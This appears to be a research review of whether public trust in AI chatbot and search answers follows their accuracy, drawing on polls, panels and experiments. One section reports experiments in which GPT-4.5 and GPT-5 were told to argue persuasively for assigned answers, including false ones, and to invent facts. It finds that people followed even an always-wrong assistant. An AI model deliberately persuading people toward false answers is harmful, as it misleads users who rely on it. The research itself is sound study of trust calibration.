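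Among users alone, trust fell by an estimated two to seven percentage points, from 43% in 2024 to between 36% and 41% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in 2025. Daily users were 47% of respondents and weekly users 18%, so these two groups account for about 28 points of the overall 33% trust rate. The rest came from occasional users and non-users. The rate among all users was 36% if no occasional user trusted AI, and 41% if occasional users were as trusting as weekly ones.

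Distrust probably grew among users. In 2024, 30% of users distrusted AI, and in 2025, 46% of all respondents did. Even if every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI, the rate among users would be 31%. Some non-users surely had no firm view, so the rate among users was probably higher.

Opinions of AI's ability on complex tasks changed less than the raw figures suggest. The share of respondents who rated it good or very good fell from 36% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, but in 2025 they could also answer that they didn't use AI for such tasks or didn't know. Excluding those people, the 2025 share was also 36%, although the share who rated AI bad or very poor rose from 43% in 2024 to 48% in 2025.

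Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) attributes part of the fall in trust among students to a neutral option that it says was new in 2025, but the 2024 results already include "neither trust nor distrust". Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier, but it used new answer options. The most popular, at 48%, was trusting AI when the output is easy to verify, and another 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only. Someone who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could have picked either of these without changing their mind. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions.

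Our World in Data points out that the survey is also not a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see it. In 2025, about 35% of developers reported that some of their visits to the site resulted from AI-related issues. The survey may therefore over-represent people who have recently had problems with AI tools, and this bias could grow if satisfied AI users stop visiting.

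### Reddit posts and decisions made by AI

Online discussion provides a more continuous record of trust than annual polls. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, collected 230,576 posts written between November 2022 and June 2025 on 39 Reddit forums. People recruited online labelled a sample of the posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, and the researchers used language models to label the rest. Trust was modestly more common than distrust over the period, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Personal experience was the reason people gave most often for their attitude.

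The study's labels cover much more than belief in answers, so a shift when a new model comes out is consistent with trust responding to accuracy but does not establish it. One of the study's examples of distrust is a complaint that GPT-4 is slow and returns an error, and one of its examples of trust is a post by someone making a physics cheat sheet. Neither poster mentions whether the model's answers were right. The human labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People post when something delights or annoys them, so the balance of posts can change a lot while most users' opinions stay the same.

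*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) measures whether people accept the use of AI in decisions, not whether they trust its answers. Between its two survey waves, the share of responses calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and average acceptance fell in five of seven scenarios. Acceptance was lowest for decisions about releasing prisoners, ending a therapy and hiring. A person can think an AI's predictions are accurate and still want a human to be responsible for a prisoner's release. The scenario closest to AI answers is probably fake news detection, which people accepted more readily, though outright rejection grew there too.

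### Trust and accuracy side by side

In tests on short factual questions, Google's AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Quinnipiac polled people before and after both tests and found no rise in trust. Few people could have noticed the improvement from their own use, so this may not mean that trust is unresponsive to accuracy. Someone would need to check about 450 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a conventional statistical test.

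Accuracy on the same questions improved more over the period covered by AP-NORC's polls. Leading models without web search scored below 40% in 2024, while Google's summaries, which use web search, later scored 91%. Public confidence also rose, which is the best evidence in these surveys that trust responds to accuracy.

It is still weak evidence, because other things changed at the same time. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who got information about the government from a chatbot every day rose from 6% to 11%, and people may have grown more comfortable with AI simply by seeing more of it. AP-NORC also asked about AI in the middle of a poll on government, facts and elections, so respondents may have been thinking of political news, where chatbots' accuracy had not clearly improved. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots repeated false claims in circulation more often in January 2026 than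 in August 2024.

Programmers' trust, by contrast, seems to have slipped in a year when AI tools became much better at writing code. Programmers may have begun to give the tools harder work as the tools improved. In 2025, 66% complained of solutions that were almost right but not quite, which makes most sense if the tools were good enough to get close.

### Trust in different products

AP-NORC asked about AI chat programs and AI-assisted search engines separately, so its polls can be used to roughly compare trust in the two. Swenson and Sanders (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results*, that 12% of adults in 2024 thought AI search results were always or often based on facts, and 8% thought so of chat programs. By 2026, both figures were 16%, but adults were still slightly less likely to think that search results were rarely or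 never factual (36%, compared with 41% for chat programs).

Trust in chatbots has caught up, but the audits show no obvious matching change in accuracy. In NPR's July 2026 test, chatbots handled false stories better than the AI summaries above search results, but the summaries varied so much by company that no single opinion of "AI search" can be right for all of them.

It is harder to tell whether people put more trust in the more accurate brands, because the audits rank the brands differently. Perplexity did best and Gemini worst in the European Broadcasting Union's study of news answers, but Gemini did far better than Perplexity in NewsGuard's test of August 2025. On accuracy problems alone, the four assistants in the broadcasters' study were nearly level, so trusting them equally on news would have been about right.

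Trust ratings for individual brands would also partly reflect how well known each brand is. Suppose 80% of adults know assistant A, 30% know assistant B, and half of those who know each one trust it. A poll of all adults would then show 40% trusting A and 15% trusting B, even though the people who know them trust them equally. This problem applies to chatbots because the University of South Carolina team found that many people now judge AI as a whole by ChatGPT. A fair comparison would ask people who use both assistants how much they trust each one on the same kind of question.

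### What the wording leaves open

Quinnipiac's answer option "only some of the time" doesn't specify a percentage. One person may choose it to mean that about half of AI answers are right. Another may think that nearly all are right but that only some are safe to use without checking, because they might act on an answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. If AI answers improved and the second person's estimate of their accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, that person's trust would have followed the improvement, but they could still give Quinnipiac the same answer as before.

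People also understand "AI" differently. AP-NORC's phrase "artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results" could include an ordinary page of links. Swenson and Sanders interviewed a man who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about the presidential election. He might sound trusting or distrustful, depending on which use earlier questions had brought to mind. Pew's question about search summaries is clearer, because it names a product and leaves out people who haven't seen it.

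Views about jobs or technology companies may also affect the answers. Between Quinnipiac University's two polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. If that mood affected answers about trust, trust could have stayed flat because people's opinion of AI's accuracy improved while their opinion of AI overall worsened. But general mood can't explain everything, since confidence in AI information grew in AP-NORC's polls even as the share expecting AI to hurt society rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. Pew found that Republicans and Democrats trusted search summaries equally, which suggests that partisanship has had little influence on that question so far.

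Most of these problems would shrink if pollsters asked people how many out of 100 AI answers on a named subject they think are right. Researchers could then compare those estimates with the AI's test results on the same subject.

### Two readings of flat trust

In 2025, Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill called it "reassuring" that most people trusted AI information only some of the time or hardly ever. A year later, trust was unchanged but use was much higher, and his colleague Chetan Jaiswal described the contradiction between people's use of AI and their low trust in it as "striking."

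Flat trust may mean that people haven't noticed AI improving. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, more than a quarter of Americans said they had never used AI tools, so they had no experience of their own to learn from. People who use AI may not be much better at noticing improvement, since 20% of adults in AP-NORC's 2026 poll found it easy to verify whether AI information is accurate, while 42% found it difficult.

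Flat trust may also be reasonable caution. Google's summaries became harder to check even as they became more accurate, and people may be asking harder questions. Suppose someone asks only simple factual questions and 85% of the answers are right. A year later, 91% of answers to simple factual questions are right, but half of this person's questions are now about the news, where 79% of answers are right. Overall, 85% of the answers this person gets are still right, so they have no reason to trust AI more, even though every kind of answer may have improved.

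Caution is a good explanation for why people say they can trust AI information "only some of the time", but a poor one for why 27% say they can hardly ever trust it, if they mean that it is usually wrong. AI answers to ordinary factual questions are usually right. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, "hardly ever" was most common among people who felt they knew hardly anything about AI, 44% of whom chose it.

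But among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, the share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time fell from 39% to 25% between the two polls. Each poll included only about 200 such people, and the makeup of this group may have changed between 2025 and 2026. If the fall is real, ignorance of recent progress probably didn't cause it.

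## Whether use changes trust, or trust decides who uses AI

Frequent AI users trust its answers much more than other people do, but that does not show that using AI raises trust. Trusting people may be quicker to start using AI and slower to give up on it. Studies that follow the same people over time have found both rises and falls in trust, but few measure whether trust comes closer to matching the accuracy of AI answers.

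In NORC's November 2025 poll, 80% of US adults who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides. The figure was 73% for weekly users, 56% for occasional users and 20% for people who never used it. Only 2% of daily users had no trust at all, compared with 43% of those who never used it.

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a similar gap worldwide. It found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Since 20% of all respondents trusted it, users must be about a tenth of the sample. About the same share, 10%, get news from chatbots each week, so the 44% probably describes people who chose a chatbot for news, not all chatbot users.

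Users also differ from non-users in ways that could affect both trust and use. In NORC's poll, 78% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives and 61% trusted its information. Among people with no more than a high school education, the figures were 50% and 41%. But education is unlikely to explain the whole link between trust and use. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, found that a person whose trust was one standard deviation above average used AI about 0.3 standard deviations more often, even after adjusting for education, age, employment, years of internet use and other factors.

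### Three explanations for the gap

NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other and that familiarity builds confidence. Reuters Institute puts more weight on trust leading to use, and describes trust as one of the things that shape who takes up chatbots for news. People who get bad answers may also give up on AI, leaving mostly trusting people among the users. If 50 of 100 users trust AI and 20 of the others quit, the share who trust it rises from 50% to about 63%, although nobody has become more trusting.

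| Explanation | What happens to one person's trust | How people who start or stop compare with others |
|---|---|---|
| Use builds trust | It rises after the person starts using AI | Newcomers start out as wary as other non-users |
| Trusting people take up AI | It stays the same after the person starts | Newcomers already trusted AI more than other non-users |
| Disappointed people leave | It falls before the person stops | People who stop trust AI less than users who stay |

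These processes can all happen at once. A one-off survey can't separate them, because each of them makes users more trusting than non-users.

The Reuters Institute has some evidence that trust affects use. In countries where more people trust chatbots for news, more people also use them for news, and this link is considerably stronger than it is for social media. The institute attributes the difference to people deciding to ask a chatbot about the news, whereas they often come across news on social media while doing something else. If exposure alone built trust, the link should be strong for social media too. But people may also have better reasons to trust chatbots than social media feeds.

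NORC's figures allow a rough test of whether using AI builds trust in it. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. Suppose each group (daily, weekly, occasional and never-users) had the same level of trust in April as in November, and everyone who began using AI more became as trusting as the group they joined. Trust among all adults would then have risen from about 43% to 50%. Quinnipiac's polls found no rise between April 2025 and March 2026, which counts against such a quick effect but doesn't rule it out, because Quinnipiac asked a different question and bad publicity about AI could have cancelled a rise.

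### How flat trust can hide changes

If trusting people are the first to take up AI, average trust can fall among both users and non-users without anyone changing their mind. For example, 400 of 1,000 adults might use AI in the first year, and 200 more might start in the second. If half of these newcomers trust AI, a smaller share than among existing users but a larger one than among non-users, their move lowers the average in both groups.

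| | Year 1: people | Year 1: trust AI | Year 2: people | Year 2: trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 300 (75%) | 600 | 400 (67%) |
| Non-users | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 1,000 | 480 (48%) |

A poll of users alone would show trust falling by eight points, and a poll of non-users alone would show it falling by ten, but it would be wrong to conclude from either that people were losing trust.

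The table would look the same if people did change their minds but the changes cancelled out. For example, 40 of the newcomers could have come to trust AI after trying it, while 40 of the original users lost trust after a run of bad answers.

For *Exploring temporal and cross-national patterns* (2025), Greussing, Guenther and colleagues surveyed separate samples of more than 4,000 people in seven countries in 2023 and 2024. Regular use of ChatGPT at least doubled in every country, but average trust in generative AI stayed at 3.4 out of 5.

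That result is weaker evidence against an effect of use than it looks. The share of people who used ChatGPT for science questions rose from 9% to 19%, and in 2024 their trust was 0.5 points higher than that of non-users. Even if every newcomer's trust had risen by 0.5 points, the average would have risen by only about 0.05. Other new users would have added a little more, but rounding the averages to one decimal place could easily hide a change that small.

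### Comparing people with themselves

Panels can do better because they let researchers compare the same person at different times. Suppose Maria uses AI about 20 days a month and rates her trust at 6 out of 7, while Paul uses it two days a month and rates his at 3. Comparing them links use with trust but doesn't show which causes which. A within-person analysis subtracts each person's own average to show whether Maria used AI more or less than she usually does. If her trust tends to be above 6 in the survey after a month of heavy use, use may be raising her trust. If she tends to use AI more than usual after surveys in which her trust was above 6, trust may be raising her use.

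The subtraction removes the effect of anything about Maria that stays the same, such as her education or temperament, but not the effect of events that change both her trust and her use, such as a new job where everyone uses AI or the release of a better model. People who never use AI can't contribute to the estimate of how use affects trust, because their use never varies.

In *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching, feedback literacy*, stable differences between students accounted for 38% of the variation in how much they engaged with AI feedback. Apart from such differences, people's attitudes and their use of AI may have small effects on each other. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* describes a 14-day diary study in which students who used AI more than usual one day felt slightly more capable the next, and students who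 felt more capable than usual then used AI slightly more. That study measured students' confidence in themselves, not their trust in AI, but the same could be true of trust.

Existing trust in AI can also lead to more trust later. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed US employees three times. They found that calculative trust (roughly, a weighing of gains against risks) led to cognitive trust, a judgement of competence, which in turn led to emotional trust. Emotional trust also fed back into cognitive trust, and cognitive trust into calculative trust. A rise in someone's trust between two surveys may therefore partly reflect how much they already trusted AI, as well as the answers they got in between.

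### Two panels of students

Trust fell in both student panels over the first six to eight months. Polyportis (2024), in *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 222 students in the Netherlands twice, eight months apart, early in ChatGPT's history. Their average trust in ChatGPT fell from 3.84 to 3.08 out of 7, and they used it less. Students whose trust dropped more also tended to cut their use more, as we would expect if disappointed people stop using it. But Polyportis measured both changes over the same eight months, so the drop in use could have come first. Students also felt much less free to use ChatGPT by the second survey, perhaps because of new university rules.

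The correlation between students' use in the first survey and their use in the second was −0.25, so heavier users at the start tended to be lighter users later. This is odd, because the correlation is normally positive when researchers ask the same people the same question twice. One possible cause is an error in matching the two sets of answers. Such an error would not affect the falls in average trust and use, but the link between the two changes might not mean much. If trusting students use ChatGPT more at any given time, subtracting one student's answers from another's would also produce a link between "change" in trust and "change" in use.

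In *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, Zhang (2026) followed 524 Chinese students for 18 months. All of them had already used generative AI when the study began. Their average trust dipped and then recovered.

| Survey | Average trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | 4.38 |
| December 2024 | 3.96 |
| June 2025 | 3.92 |
| December 2025 | 4.49 |

If Zhang's study had ended after a year, it would have shown only a decline, as Polyportis's did. The recovery might reflect better models, more skilful use or a change in how universities and the public regarded AI. Chinese universities were moving from banning AI to encouraging it. The study had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't separate these causes. Students' technical concerns, which included doubts about accuracy, fell steadily from 6.08 to 4.02. Students seem to have become less worried about errors even while their trust was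 falling, which makes it hard to attribute the dip to wrong answers.

Students who trusted AI more at the start were more likely to say 18 months later that they would keep using it. Zhang's model doesn't control for how much they intended to keep using it at the start, so the link may already have existed then. The sample was 81% female and almost entirely from the humanities and social sciences. Zhang reports that no students dropped out, which is very unusual for an 18-month panel.

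### What dropout does to a panel

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed a larger panel of Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025. The share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%, according to *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), a draft description of the data. But the panel lost about half its members over that period, so the number of AI users in it fell.

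| | First survey | Sixth survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 766 | 459 | −40% |
| Non-users | 241 | 55 | −77% |
| Everyone | 1,007 | 514 | −49% |

The panel ended with fewer users than it began with. If nobody had started or stopped using AI, non-users must have been almost twice as likely as users to leave the panel. If both groups had left at the same rate, 123 non-users would have remained, and 68 of them must have become users to bring the number down to 55. The totals fit either explanation. According to Henestrosa's notes, non-users who had no intention of using AI were also excluded, which may have contributed to the rise and makes the panel a poor guide to people who reject AI altogether.

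Dropout can distort measured trust in the same way, making it seem to rise if people who dislike AI leave the study first. Researchers can limit the problem by calculating changes only for people who stay and by checking whether those who left had different initial levels of trust, but they can't know how the leavers' trust changed afterwards. The people who stay may also settle into giving the same answers. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, a panel study of trust in institutions, tested for this and found that it did not alter the study's conclusions.

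The Tübingen panel is well suited to studying how users' trust changes. Ehrhardt's conference abstract, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, describes within-person tests of whether finding an AI more useful or more creepy than usual predicts trust in the next survey, and whether changes in trust predict willingness to hand over tasks. It reports no results. It gives the number of people in the sixth survey as 434, while Henestrosa gives 514, perhaps because the analysis excluded some respondents. The data and codebook are public, and in January 2026 IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* listed several analyses as in progress.

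Ehrhardt's trust question is about each person's "favorite" AI, so the results could hide a loss of trust. Someone who loses trust in ChatGPT and switches to Claude may report high trust both times, because the second rating is of a different product.

### Four weeks with Snapchat's chatbot

*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) examines how trust develops from near the start of use. The researchers recruited 27 young Swedes and Norwegians with little experience of My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, and asked them to use it in daily life for four weeks in 2024 and answer open-ended questions at three points. Twenty-five people completed all three rounds.

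Trust moved in both directions. One participant wrote that asking My AI questions had become more natural after a month. Others grew more critical as they noticed errors, advertising or a lack of openness about how the system worked, and several planned to stop using it when the study ended. A later survey of My AI users would find more satisfied people because the disappointed ones had left.

Trust depended on what people expected of My AI as well as on how it performed. People who treated it as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who treated it as a social chatbot were more forgiving of imprecise answers. Many happily followed its suggestions when little was at stake (one praised its carbonara recipe) but would not rely on it for scientific facts. Nearly everyone was unsure what Snapchat did with their data, so some of the distrust was unrelated to the accuracy of its answers.

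The participants came from the researchers' own networks, and the study had no comparison group. It shows that a month's use can raise some people's trust and lower others', but it is too small to tell which is more common.

### Assigning use at random

Researchers can remove the selection problem by assigning AI use at random. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia report an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Direct exposure to generative AI made people's attitudes towards it more positive. This is the best evidence here that exposure itself has an effect. However, a favourable attitude to a technology is not the same as believing its answers, and a single online experiment can't show the effect of months of use.

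Exposure also leads to more use. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of 453 professionals for writing tasks. Two weeks later, this group was twice as likely as the others to use it at work, and after two months it was still 1.6 times as likely. So people can start using AI because someone introduced them to it, even if they did not trust it more than others did beforehand.

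Longer experiments have usually varied something other than whether people use AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, and randomly assigned the kind of conversation and whether it was by text or voice. They measured trust at the end, but since everyone used the chatbot, the experiment can't show whether using it raised trust. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) randomly assigned attempts at persuasion and also measured trust.

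*AI Usage in Research and Attitudes Towards AI*, a registered trial with academic researchers, comes closer to answering the question. It uses random assignment as an "instrument", comparing everyone assigned to AI with everyone who was not, whether or not they kept using it. Suppose the assignment raises the share of regular users by 20 percentage points and average trust by 4 points out of 100. If the assignment affects trust only by changing who uses AI, then regular use raised trust by about 4/0.20, or 20 points, among those who took it up because of the assignment. People who try AI and quit in disappointment remain in the comparison, so their quitting can't inflate the result.

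On present evidence, trying AI for the first time probably improves people's opinion of it, but their trust often falls over the following months as they discover its faults. It may recover later, as it did among Zhang's students. None of these effects looks large enough to explain the 60-point gap between NORC's daily users and never-users, which probably comes largely from differences in who starts using AI and who keeps using it.

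### Whether experience brings trust closer to accuracy

Even a clear rise in trust would not show whether experience had improved people's judgement. Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time. A newcomer who expected 50% of its answers to be right and now expects 80% has become better calibrated, while an enthusiast who went from expecting 90% to expecting 95% has become less so. An ordinary agree-or-disagree scale would record both changes only as increased trust.

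Polyportis and Zhang asked people how much they agreed that AI is reliable, secure or credible, and these questions have no correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues had readers estimate how likely each AI answer was to be right. A panel study could measure both calibration and discrimination by repeating this task with new AI answers in each survey.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) collected both beliefs and test results by surveying students and staff at a German campus three times over six months and giving them four mathematical problems. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and average ratings of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8. But ratings of how safe their data was with AI fell from 5.9 to 4.9, so trust didn't rise with use in every respect.

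The study surveyed only 21 people in the first round, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. New people joined between rounds, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so the rise in rated reliability may partly reflect a change in who answered. The researchers ran no statistical tests.

The study compared people's confidence with their accuracy across problems of varying difficulty, not over time. People's answers were right 95% of the time on the easiest problem and 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, their confidence that the solution was correct exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Frequent users of AI can evidently be badly overconfident on hard problems. But the accuracy figures are for the answers people submitted, not for ChatGPT's answers, and they don't show whether the overconfidence grew or shrank with experience.

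Greussing and colleagues also tested people's knowledge of AI's weaknesses, using three true-or-false statements about the quality of AI-generated information. In 2024, people who used ChatGPT for science questions, the most trusting group, did better overall than non-users, although not in Germany, Australia or the United States. Yet between 2023 and 2024 these users' scores rose significantly only in South Korea, where their trust fell slightly. This suggests that a year of wider use taught people little about AI's limits.

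Experience with AI may improve people's judgement of it only when they check its answers. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students and found the usual gap, with frequent users rating their trust at 3.43 out of 5 and infrequent users at 2.85. They also interviewed four students. One had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist. Another checked its output, found it "accurate or close enough" and came to trust it more, though not for important tasks. An equally frequent user who never checked could have missed both the invented references and the evidence that other answers were sound.

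## How people learn from right and wrong answers

People's reliance on a chatbot follows its accuracy fairly well when someone tells them which answers were right, but otherwise may not follow it at all. The most direct evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues. Older research found that people who aren't told the right answers can sometimes judge an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them. This works badly on subjects they know little about, which are the ones they are most likely to ask a chatbot about.

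### Five conversations with an assistant

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and students scored about 49%, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not it was correct.

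In the first two experiments, each participant had five conversations with the assistant. The first four covered questions on which the participant had felt sure, and the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of them. The fifth covered a question on which the participant felt unsure. Here the assistant always disagreed with the participant's answer, and it was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record.

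After each conversation, the 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer, but the 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. The table gives the share who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

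The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people were unsure of their first answers. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times.

Even with feedback, 61% of students followed the assistant that had always been wrong. That choice can be reasonable. Suppose a student expected the assistant to be like chatbots they had used before, and gave that experience the same weight as ten answers from the assistant, nine of them right. After four wrong answers, the student would estimate that the assistant is right nine times out of 14, or 64%. A student with no idea of the answer would do better to follow a source that accurate than to toss a coin.

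On a two-option question, an assistant known to be wrong every time is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can choose the other answer. But doing so only makes sense to someone who thinks the assistant is misleading them on purpose. Students who had encountered the always-wrong assistant thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

Feedback led students to trust the assistant less when it was less accurate, but it did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Across Experiment 1, students were right on 51% of the final questions before the conversation and 47% after it. When an assistant that had always been right argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, 96% of students accepted it. A good track record can therefore make a system's rare errors more persuasive.

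### When people already knew the answer

Experiment 3 removed two weaknesses of the first two experiments. The researchers assigned feedback at random within a single group of 420 students, and the final question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence. That confidence averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every student who switched made an error. About half the students (203) talked with the assistant, while the rest saw only a one-line hint naming the answer it recommended.

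| Form of advice | Earlier record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students again relied far more on the assistant with the good record. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant did slightly better in conversation (48% versus 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The one-line hints produced a similar pattern at a lower level. Students may therefore have learned only whether the source was a good guide, without developing any rapport with it in the conversations.

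Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high, falls when people see errors, and does not grow through good experience. The first two experiments fit that view, since about 90% of students followed the assistant even without feedback, leaving little room for trust to rise. But in Experiment 3, feedback on an always-right assistant seems to have built trust. Among students who conversed with that assistant, 67% of those who received feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who received none. With roughly 50 students in each group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

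### Human advisers

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited adults online and gave all of them feedback. Some discussed the questions with GPT-5 and others with another participant, who had the same instructions to persuade. The adviser, whether GPT-5 or a person, was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. In total, 263 people completed a final conversation.

| Adviser | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser right half the time |
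|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

The adviser's record made a difference of 35 percentage points for GPT-5 and six for the human adviser, and the six-point difference could be chance. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers.

People rated GPT-5's reliability at 5.4 out of 7 if it had always been right and 4.3 if it had been right half the time, but a better record made no clear difference to the human advisers' ratings. This may be because the human advisers often gave bad reasons. When arguing for a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One defended a true answer by saying that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, arguing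 for answers that the researchers had assigned to them, so the result does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or an electrician.

### Errors that people notice but do not act on

After the conversations, participants rated how often their assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. In Experiment 2, without feedback, students gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and both the half-right and always-wrong ones 4.0. They had noticed some of the errors, yet they followed all three assistants equally often in the last conversation. Even with feedback, students' behaviour did not fully match their opinions. In Experiment 1, those with the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them took its final piece of advice.

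Students also resisted some false claims as they heard them. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, students who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable, so rejecting an error didn't make them any warier of its next answer.

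This ability to resist errors depends on confidence. Across all four experiments, a true answer had an estimated advantage over a false one of only about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own view, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. However, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

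If people's stated trust in AI also differs from their use of its answers outside the laboratory, a survey could find that trust had fallen after a run of errors even though people were still accepting AI answers as before. The trust ratings didn't consistently track accuracy either. In Experiment 3, students who received no feedback gave similar estimates of the assistant's error rate, whatever the actual rate was.

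Several features of these experiments probably made people rely on the assistant more than they would in everyday use. The assistant was trying to persuade people, and the researchers had allowed it to invent facts. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, earned nothing extra for right answers, and had only two options. No popular chatbot is wrong every time, and five conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use. The group without feedback included only students, so its result may not apply to older adults. These features matter less when comparing people with and without feedback, because both groups faced the same assistant.

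### Learning from agreement

In other experiments, people have learned an adviser's quality without feedback. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people estimated the years of historical events and saw an adviser's estimates, each with a range. According to Jones and colleagues, people could recognize a bad adviser from these numbers. An adviser who gives a range of 1100 to 2020 for the signing of the US constitution obviously has little idea, and one who says 1450 is obviously wrong. An estimate of 1778 is close to the true date and fits what many people half remember.

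A two-option answer gives away much less, but people can still compare it with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why this can work. If a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then

$$\text{agreement rate} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A person and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the person does better than chance, a more accurate adviser will agree with them more often. How much more often depends on the person's own accuracy.

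| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 59% | 18 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

In general, if a participant's first answers are right a fraction *a* of the time, the gap in how often two advisers agree with the participant is 2*a* − 1 times the gap in the advisers' accuracy. On a quiz about historical dates in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants' first answers were right 59% of the time. At that level, if one adviser were 20 points more accurate than another, the more accurate one would agree with the participant less than four points more often, a difference that would take a long time to notice.

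People can do better than simply counting how often an adviser agrees with them if they give more weight to questions they feel sure about, because their own answers to those are usually better. Someone might be right 95% of the time when sure and 50% when unsure. An adviser's disagreement is then strong evidence of an error when the person is sure, but uninformative when the person is unsure. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy "agreement-in-confidence".

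In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and heard advice from four simulated advisers, two of them right 80% of the time and two right 60% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half did not. In both groups, the more accurate advisers changed people's judgements more. Each participant made 500 judgements, so they had 100 times as many chances to learn as the students who talked to GPT-4.5.

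### When agreement misleads

The formula fails if a person and an adviser tend to make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung created this problem in a second experiment, again with 46 people. Participants were right on about seven judgements out of ten. One adviser usually repeated their mistakes, so it agreed with them on eight out of ten but was right on six. Another usually disagreed when they were wrong, so it agreed on six and was right on eight.

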